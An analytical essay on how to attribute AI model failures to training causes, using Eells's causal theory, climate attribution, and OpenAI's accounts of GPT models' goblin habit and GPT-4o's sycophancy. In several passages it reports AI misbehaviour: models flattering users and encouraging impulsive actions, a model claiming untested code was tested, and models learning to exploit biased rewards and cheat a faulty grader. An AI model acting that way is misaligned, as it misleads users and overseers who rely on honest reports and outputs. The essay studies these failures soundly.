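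In both studies, the two copies continued training on the same dataset, so the results concern chance variation. They don't show that a source introduced halfway through training comes too late to matter. Barriers are also only indirect evidence about failures, because Kwok and colleagues note that networks with no barrier between them can still give different answers to individual inputs. But the BERT copies that had learned different ways of judging sentences did lie in separate regions, so sometimes the region does determine the failure. Developers would have to test the continuations for a particular failure to find out when it becomes fixed.

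### Sources without a moment of their own

In real pretraining, forum threads are usually scattered throughout the data, so no checkpoint comes just before or just after them. The only checkpoint before them is the untrained network, and the only one after them is the finished model, whose probability of failure is 100% because it fails. Any other source spread through the data would have the same endpoints. Unless leaving that source out made failure certain, Eells's test would imply that the model failed because of it, even if the source seemed irrelevant to the failure, such as a collection of soup recipes.

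Developers could treat each batch as a separate event, although a batch also contains other text and may change the chance of failure only slightly. If about half of the copies fail, developers would need nearly two million copies from each checkpoint to measure a change of 0.1 percentage points with a margin of error of the same size.

Peressini finds a related difficulty in Eells's theory itself, which requires the probability to jump whenever a causally relevant event occurs. On its way to the hole, the ball passes through infinitely many positions, and its arrival at each is also relevant. If the probability jumps every time, it never settles to a value from which the final jump could start. This version of the problem doesn't arise in training, which consists of a finite number of updates. One of Peressini's suggested remedies is to look for a sudden change in the slope of the probability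 instead of a jump. That could help with a source that enters partway through training and continues to the end, because it might change the slope even if no single batch has a visible effect. It can't help with a source that is present from the first batch.

### Pre-emption and the choice of checkpoints

Eells's theory also has trouble with pre-emption. At the first company described earlier, which used dialogues only if its software didn't find enough forum threads, runs failed 50% of the time with the threads and 80% of the time with the dialogues. If the search had an even chance of succeeding, the probability of failure was 65% beforehand and fell to 50% when the software found enough threads. It then rose to 90% as the model gradually learned the posters' habit. By Eells's definitions, the model failed *despite* the threads, although it learned the habit from them. Holding other causes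 fixed doesn't help, since the dialogues were missing only because the software had found the threads.

The philosopher Douglas Ehring criticized Eells's theory over pre-emption in 1994. Eells (2002), in *Propensity trajectories, preemption, and the identity of events*, returned to the problem using a particular conception of events and a thesis about them. How we distinguish events can change the verdict here. Suppose failing through the posters' habit counts as a different event from failing through the dialogues. The probability of the first event was 22.5% before the search and 45% after it, so the threads raised it. But the developers wanted to know why their model reports untested code as tested, not why it does so in the style of a forum. And if every difference in how a failure came about makes it a different failure, almost anything in the data could count as a cause of it.

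Igal Kvart's theory, which the encyclopedia presents in simplified form, lets the comparison include later events. He looks for an *increaser*, an event after the suspected cause such that, given this event, the effect is more probable with the cause than without it. The absence of the dialogues is an increaser for the threads, because without the dialogues 50% of runs fail with the threads and 10% fail without them. The suspected cause then counts as a cause unless some further event cancels or reverses the increase. Events that the suspected cause brought about can't disqualify it, so it doesn't matter if the posters' habit screens off the threads. Kvart's theory therefore gives the intuitive answer. However, his definition refers to causes, and to apply it developers need runs without the threads in which the later event also happened. They can't get those runs by copying the actual run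 from checkpoints after the threads.

Pre-emption also shows that the developers' conclusion can depend on which checkpoints they have. If they had none between the search and the halfway point, they would see the share go straight from 65% to 90% and conclude that the model failed because of the threads. In the story with the documentation, developers without a checkpoint from the low point would miss the fall to 25%. Eells's definitions refer to the probability "shortly" before and after the cause, but don't specify how short the interval should be.

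Saving more checkpoints tends to make the "because of" score too small, because the score uses the lowest estimated share. Suppose the true share stays at 70% and developers estimate it at ten checkpoints with 20 copies each. The lowest of the ten estimates would typically be around 54% by chance alone.

Eells's verdict on the sliced golf ball that bounces off a tree into the hole also depends on the ball's chance of going in just before the club struck it. If the golfer had been better, that chance might have been higher than the chance for a ball heading for the tree, and the verdict would change from "because of" to "despite". The encyclopedia expresses doubt that our judgement about the slice would change too. Likewise, the same threads could get opposite verdicts in two runs just because one run was already more likely to fail.

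### Taking the weather as given

Climate scientists disagree about a similar way of explaining single events. The usual, risk-based method estimates how much warming changed the probability of a class of events, such as summers above a certain temperature. The storyline approach takes the atmospheric circulation as it occurred and examines what warming contributed to the particular event. *A Common Framework for Approaches to Extreme Event Attribution* (Shepherd, 2016) compares the storyline approach to accident investigation.

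A study of the 2011 drought and heatwave in Texas found that natural variability was the main factor, but attributed about 0.7 °C, or 20% of the heatwave's magnitude, to human-caused warming. Another study found that Europe's cold winter of 2010 was unusually warm for the atmospheric circulation at the time, so in Eells's terms, the cold occurred despite the warming.

What the approach leaves out is any effect of warming on the circulation itself. If E is the extreme event and D the circulation that led to it, and E hardly ever happens without D, then for small changes:

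change in P(E) ≈ P(D) × change in P(E given D) + P(E given D) × change in P(D)

The storyline approach estimates the first term and omits the second. Shepherd concedes that this is only a partial attribution. He defends it by arguing that climate models predict the direct effects of warming much more reliably than changes in circulation, so combining the two can obscure a well-supported finding with a very uncertain one. He would assume that the circulation hasn't changed unless there is strong reason to think it has.

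Lloyd and Oreskes report in *Climate Change Attribution* that most specialists reacted very negatively, and that some called such proposals a weakening of standards. The dispute also reached the courts. *Climate change attribution and legal contexts* (Lloyd and Shepherd, 2021) discusses *Juliana v. United States*, in which the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth used storylines to argue that warming had harmed the plaintiffs or would harm them. The government's expert replied that Trenberth had failed to make his case. Lloyd and Oreskes think neither method is right in every context, because the choice depends on whether people are more worried about overestimating harm or underestimating it.

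A checkpoint plays the same role as the circulation, and it can hide part of a cause's effect in the same way. Buschow, Friederichs and Hense (2024), in *Reconciling risk-based and storyline attribution with Bayes theorem*, show how the two methods are related. Their measure is the probability with warming divided by the probability without it:

ratio for the event, given the conditions = ratio for the event and conditions together / ratio for the conditions alone

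If warming doesn't affect the conditions, they are equally likely with or without it, so the ratio for the conditions alone is 1. Taking them as given then generally strengthens the attribution, because it removes irrelevant variation. But taking them as given can weaken the attribution if warming does affect them. For example, judging August's heat given that July was already hot leaves out the warming that made July hot.

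Now suppose forum threads run through all of training. Halfway through, 60% of models trained with them exaggerate their results, compared with 15% of models trained without them. Of the models that exaggerate, 85% go on to fail, whether or not the second half contains threads. The probability of exaggerating at the halfway point and then failing is therefore 51% with the threads and 12.75% without them, a ratio of 4. The ratio for exaggerating at the halfway point is also 4, so the ratio for failing, given a checkpoint that exaggerates, is 4/4 = 1, and the threads seem to make no difference. Their whole effect was already in the weights that the developers took as given. To include it, the developers would have to start from a checkpoint saved before the first thread.

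Shepherd also warns of a mistake that is possible in training too. The atmosphere is chaotic, so any small change to a simulation alters the outcome, and if the real event was extreme, almost any change will tend to make it milder. Suppose only 10% of the copies from a checkpoint fail when trained on the original data, and the deployed model was one of them. If the developers train copies without the threads and 90% turn out sound, they might credit the removal, although 90% would have been sound anyway. They can guard against this by comparing those copies with copies trained on the original data, and with copies trained after removing the same amount of unrelated text.

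## What published explanations of model failures establish

Outsiders can't restart a company's training from a checkpoint, and they rarely learn how often a training recipe fails, so when a deployed model fails they depend on its developers' published explanation. OpenAI has published unusually detailed explanations of two such failures, a habit of mentioning goblins and an episode of excessive flattery. In both cases OpenAI had good evidence about particular models, but both the company and its readers drew conclusions that went beyond it.

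### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company accidentally rewarded such metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, and the habit spread to ordinary answers.

The earliest evidence is that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52% after the launch of GPT-5.1. These figures help establish the effect that a token-level claim would explain, but not its cause. A new model differs from the old one in many ways, and users may have asked it different things. Also, OpenAI checked these two words because a safety researcher had already noticed them, and anyone who checks enough words will find some that have become more common.

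The mentions rose further with GPT-5.4. Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality. These figures compare outputs under two sets of instructions, so they don't support a type-level claim about training. The personality is a system prompt, text that the software places before the user's message, and it includes an instruction to use playful language. A model trained without any reward for mentioning creatures might also mention them more often under such a prompt, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games.

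OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread the goblins more evenly. This counts against a trend among writers in general, but a fashion among nerdy writers could produce the same concentration. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped when OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March, which is good token-level evidence that the prompt caused many of the goblins in that model's outputs. It doesn't explain why training had produced a model that reacted to the prompt this way.

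OpenAI then examined the training by using Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This is evidence of a mechanism, and it comes from the models' actual history. Comparing answers to the same task also addresses the worry about fantasy games. The creature answers may have scored higher only because they were more playful, but training would still have made the creature words more probable, because it makes a high-scoring answer more probable as a whole.

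OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. A share of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets (16 out of 21). With exactly 21 independent datasets, a reward unrelated to goblins would do at least this well about 1.3% of the time. The result would be weaker evidence if OpenAI had checked dozens of rewards and picked the one that stood out.

Another experiment gives some support to the type-level claim that rewarding a model for certain words makes it use them habitually. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers built a preference for certain words into the model that scored the answers. The trained model learned to exploit this preference on both datasets, and the biased score kept rising while an unbiased score levelled off or fell. When exploitation began and how fast it grew varied widely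 across the experiments. Some other biases were never exploited, perhaps because the model seldom produced the rewarded behaviour to begin with, so there was little to reinforce.

### Did the habit spread from the Nerdy personality?

The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, so OpenAI still had to explain why goblins appeared in answers written without it. It tracked how often goblins appeared during training with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, one rate might rise from 1% to 4% of answers while the other rises from 0.01% to 0.04%.

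This is token-level evidence about how a habit developed in an actual run, and it is consistent with the reward having changed weights that the model uses under every prompt. But a common cause, such as creature words in other training data, could also make both rates rise together. OpenAI could have separated these explanations by continuing training from the same checkpoint with and without the reward.

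Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of spreading in a controlled experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned small open models on example answers that all mentioned a goblin, under a single system prompt. After training under a persona prompt, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under that prompt but only 0.4% under others. The goblin mentions also stayed largely confined when the prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

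The result changed when the model was first trained to mention goblins without any system prompt. After that stage alone, the model mentioned goblins in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts. Adding the persona training raised this to 68.0%, so persona training now had a large effect outside its own prompt. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, the Nerdy reward may have spread goblin mentions widely only because the models already had a mild tendency to make them. The reward and the earlier tendency would then be joint causes.

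These experiments trained models to imitate examples rather than to earn rewards, and the difference may matter. Zhao, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding problems with a faulty grader, and it learned to cheat in about 50% of answers under the training prompt. It also cheated in 42% to 55% of answers under three other prompts, including one that told it not to. So a habit learned from rewards under one prompt can carry over to other prompts at a similar rate, although this training prompt described an ordinary programmer rather than an eccentric persona.

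OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned creatures even more than GPT-5.4. It searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a rewarded model writes more about creatures, and developers then use its answers for further fine-tuning.

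The creature words in the data minimally support a token-level claim about GPT-5.5 by showing that the suspected cause was present. They also supply a step in the mechanism. But any large collection of text contains some mentions of goblins, and OpenAI doesn't report how many would be normal or how many of these examples came from models trained with the Nerdy reward.

### Successive models are not separate draws

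To fix the problem, OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data. It doesn't report retraining a model with only the reward removed, so even if later models stop mentioning goblins, that won't show which change was responsible.

The sequence of models can't replace such an experiment. An unlucky seed is an unlikely explanation for several failing models in a row only if the models are independent. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of picking up the goblin habit by itself, and a 90% chance if it learns from the outputs of a model that already has it. The chance that three independent models all have the habit is 0.1%. If each model learns from the one before, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8%, and bad luck in the first model could explain the habit in all three.

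Almost every training run that rewards playful language may end with some overused joke, and a lucky early answer may have made the joke about goblins in this run. In that case, the reward has a large effect on the rate of verbal tics in general but a small effect on the rate of goblin tics. The probability of necessity could still be high for the goblins, since few models would become fixated on them without the reward. Developers who want to prevent the next tic need to know the rate of tics in general, and filtering out creature words won't change that rate much.

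### What the mechanism adds

Despite these gaps, OpenAI knows things it could not have learned from any pair of failure rates. Its Nerdy reward scored creature words higher, those words became more common during training, and many of them appeared in the data for a later model. We would expect all of this if the reward contributed to the goblins, but a general fashion for goblins would give us no reason to expect that particular reward to stand out. Fenton-Glynn's definition also requires facts of this kind about the actual run. I think the case that the reward contributed to the goblins in Nerdy answers is strong, and the case that it contributed to those in other answers is reasonable.

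The same evidence is much weaker support for the claim that the models would not have had the habit without the reward. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) derives bounds on the probability that an effect would not have occurred without its cause, for cases where investigators have evidence about each step between the two. Even under ideal conditions, such evidence may narrow the bounds only modestly, because observing every step doesn't establish that each one depended on the step before it.

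Suppose three claims each have a 90% probability: the creature words would not have become common in training without the reward, they would not have entered the later data if they had not been common in training, and the later model would not have had the habit without them in its data. If these probabilities are independent and there is no other route from reward to habit, the probability of necessity is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so a longer chain would need a higher probability at each link to reach the same figure.

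The reward may well also act by another route within one model, making goblins more common under all prompts by changing shared weights, without any reuse of the model's answers. *Mediated probabilities of causation* (2024) divides the probability of causation into a part that runs through an intermediate step and a part that doesn't. This division is useful here because filtering the fine-tuning data blocks only the part that runs through the data. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid and Murtas, 2014) obtains bounds by assuming that a cause acts only through the intermediate step and that nothing confounds the comparison. OpenAI's evidence doesn't establish either assumption.

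A news report shows how easily these distinctions are lost. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* calls the training of the Nerdy personality "the culprit" and says the personality "drove" 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. OpenAI had written that Nerdy responses *accounted for* that share and that the reward was one of many small incentives that shape a model, though it also called its finding the "root cause".

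### When the failure is a matter of degree

OpenAI never states how many mentions of goblins count as a failure, and remarks that a single one could be charming. The 175% increase is hard to judge without a starting rate, because it could be a rise from 4 to 11 mentions per 100,000 responses or from 400 to 1,100.

"The reward caused the failure" isn't definite enough to be true or false without a threshold for what counts as failure. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 12 of every 10,000 responses, and would have done so in 4 without the reward. If failure means 10 or more mentions, the reward made the difference, but if it means 3 or more, the model would have failed anyway. An investigator who sets the threshold after seeing the results can reach either conclusion.

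It is usually better to claim that the reward raised the rate by a certain amount. In favourable cases, such a claim is also easier to carry over from many runs to one. Suppose every run with the reward produces a model with 10 to 14 mentions per 10,000 responses, and every run without it produces one with 3 to 5. If the deployed model has 12, the reward added between 7 and 9, whichever run without the reward we pair it with. The choice of pairing hardly matters because the rate varies much less within each recipe than between the two.

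If the ranges overlap, it is again uncertain whether the reward increased goblin mentions in a particular model. Suppose runs with the reward produce 2 to 20 mentions and runs without it produce 1 to 15. A model with 12 mentions might have produced more without the reward. Developers therefore still need to know how much runs vary, and OpenAI has not published that information for the goblins.

### GPT-4o and causes that work together

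On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. OpenAI soon withdrew the update and published two explanations within a week.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to the company's excessive focus on short-term feedback. A longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but they "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

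As an invented example, suppose training combines several rewards, with weights that add up to 1. The main reward is 1 point lower for a flattering answer than for an honest one, the user feedback reward is 3 points higher, and the other new rewards are the same for both.

| Rewards in use | Weight of main reward | Weight of feedback | Weight of other rewards | Advantage of the flattering answer |
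|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Feedback added | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Others added | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Everything added | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |

Training encourages flattery only in the last row. Removing either the feedback reward or the other changes would prevent this, so both are causes by the simplest counterfactual test. Calling the feedback reward "the cause" wrongly implies that the other changes weren't causes. The probability of necessity is 1 for both, and because these probabilities add up to 2, they can't be shares of the blame.

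The type-level effect of each change also depends on whether the other is present. The feedback reward never produces flattery in the old recipe but always does in the new one. Developers who add changes to the old recipe one at a time will find nothing wrong with either. To find the joint cause, they have to start from the full update and remove changes one at a time, but this method misses causes that are each sufficient alone. Testing every combination avoids both problems, but ten changes would require 1,024 recipes, even without repeating any with different seeds.

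OpenAI says that it often tests many minor adjustments independently and then combines them, which makes a joint cause quite plausible, but its evidence is also compatible with a single cause. It had no specific evaluation for sycophancy before the launch, so a change could look beneficial on its own and still make the model more sycophantic. Its trials with a small number of users were also a weak safeguard, because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which favor a flattering model if users reward flattery. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no retraining with any of the changes left out.

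Others have since retold the joint explanation as a single cause. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic models mislead novices, reports that OpenAI attributed the problem to the new reward based on user ratings. It mentions the weakening of the main reward but omits memory and fresher data. OpenAI's own first explanation and its choice of example encouraged that reading.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested several possible sources of sycophancy separately. They count agreement as sycophancy only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. In three collections of human preferences between answers, people favoured the more agreeable answer only slightly, and often in cases where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the general claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter, although none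 of these collections contains the ratings that OpenAI used.

They also trained a small Llama model with automated judges that gave extra weight to a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, and trained it again with judges that favoured the opposite. The rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% in the first group and 36.93% in the second, and it was higher in the first group for all 20 values. However, the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and for 20 values picked at random the differences went in both directions. These results support a type-level claim about some judges in one recipe, but saying that such a judge "caused the sycophancy" of a particular model would be odd, because the model would have agreed inappropriately about 37% of the time anyway.

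The largest effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found came from placing a short profile of the user before the question, not from training. Across 14 finished models, the profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for one Claude model to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had said that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. If memory works like these profiles, part of what users saw in April 2025 may have come from the text that ChatGPT supplied to the model rather than from its new weights. The study did not test combinations of these sources, so its results can't confirm or refute OpenAI's explanation.

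### Which decisions need which claim

Dawid and colleagues distinguish questions about the effects of causes from questions about the causes of effects. Developers planning the next training recipe are asking about the effects of causes, so they need a type-level claim. If a source raises the failure rate, they have a reason to remove it even if it had no effect on the model they deployed. If dropping a source would lead to something worse, as with the forum threads that kept the dialogues out, the fact that it caused the last failure is a poor reason to drop it.

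People who change a model also need to know how the change affects everything else they care about. In late October 2026, OpenAI updated the model behind the free version of ChatGPT to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures. The update changed both length and tone, so these results don't show whether reducing flattery contributed to the errors.

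Developers can often repair or withdraw a deployed model without establishing what in its training caused the failure. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version on the Monday, before it had published either explanation. It needed to know only that the new model was flattering people and that the old one was better. It also addressed Codex's mentions of goblins by adding an instruction not to mention creatures unless they were relevant.

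More precise repairs depend on how the finished model works, which can differ from how it came to work that way. Removing the Nerdy reward from future training does not change existing weights. Retiring the Nerdy prompt reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking, and would have done so even if the habit had a different origin.

Responsibility for harm that has already happened generally requires a token-level claim. A court that relies on a doubled risk is using rates only as evidence for such a claim. If a data supplier and a team that designed a reward each made the difference between harm and no harm, both contributed, and the causal facts don't determine how to divide the cost between them. People can also be responsible for taking an unreasonable risk, whether or not it led to harm. That judgement depends on the rates and on what those people could have known about them.

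Some token-level claims about responsibility are easy to establish. Before OpenAI launched the April update to GPT-4o, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in its trials liked it. If OpenAI had held the update back, users would not have encountered its sycophancy that month. We can be confident of that without knowing which training change caused the sycophancy.

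### Should investigators stop at type-level claims?

There is a serious case for making no causal claims about individual models. Other researchers can test a type-level claim by training more models and counting failures, but more runs often can't settle whether a particular model would have been sound without a given factor. A large company also has so many rewards and datasets that a determined investigator could probably find a plausible explanation for almost any failure. Once the company announces a root cause, people may stop looking for others. On this view, investigators should report what happened during training and give failure rates where they have them, but not say what caused the individual model's failure.

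However, nobody is likely to train GPT-5.5 twenty times with the Nerdy reward and twenty times without it. If investigators are limited to type-level claims, they will have to say almost nothing about the largest models or rely on small ones that may behave differently. They would also ignore the records of the run that produced the deployed model, which matters most because people use that model. OpenAI said in 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one training run in a hundred goes wrong and the company deploys the result, those people will be using a faulty model even though the other 99 runs went well.

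Developers also discover what to test by tracing individual failures. OpenAI would have had little reason to measure how a personality reward affected use of the word "goblin" before goblins appeared in its models' answers. And when a company uses one model's answers to train the next, it needs to know what that particular model picked up and which datasets now contain it, because it can't work out which files to clean from an average over hypothetical runs.

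I find this second case more convincing, but it supports some token-level claims better than others. OpenAI's records support the claim that the Nerdy reward contributed to the goblins in its models' answers, and the support is stronger for answers under the Nerdy prompt than for the rest. They don't justify the claim that GPT-5.5 would have been free of goblins without that reward. The published evidence on GPT-4o supports only the weaker claims that the April update made the model more sycophantic and that several parts of the update are plausible contributors.
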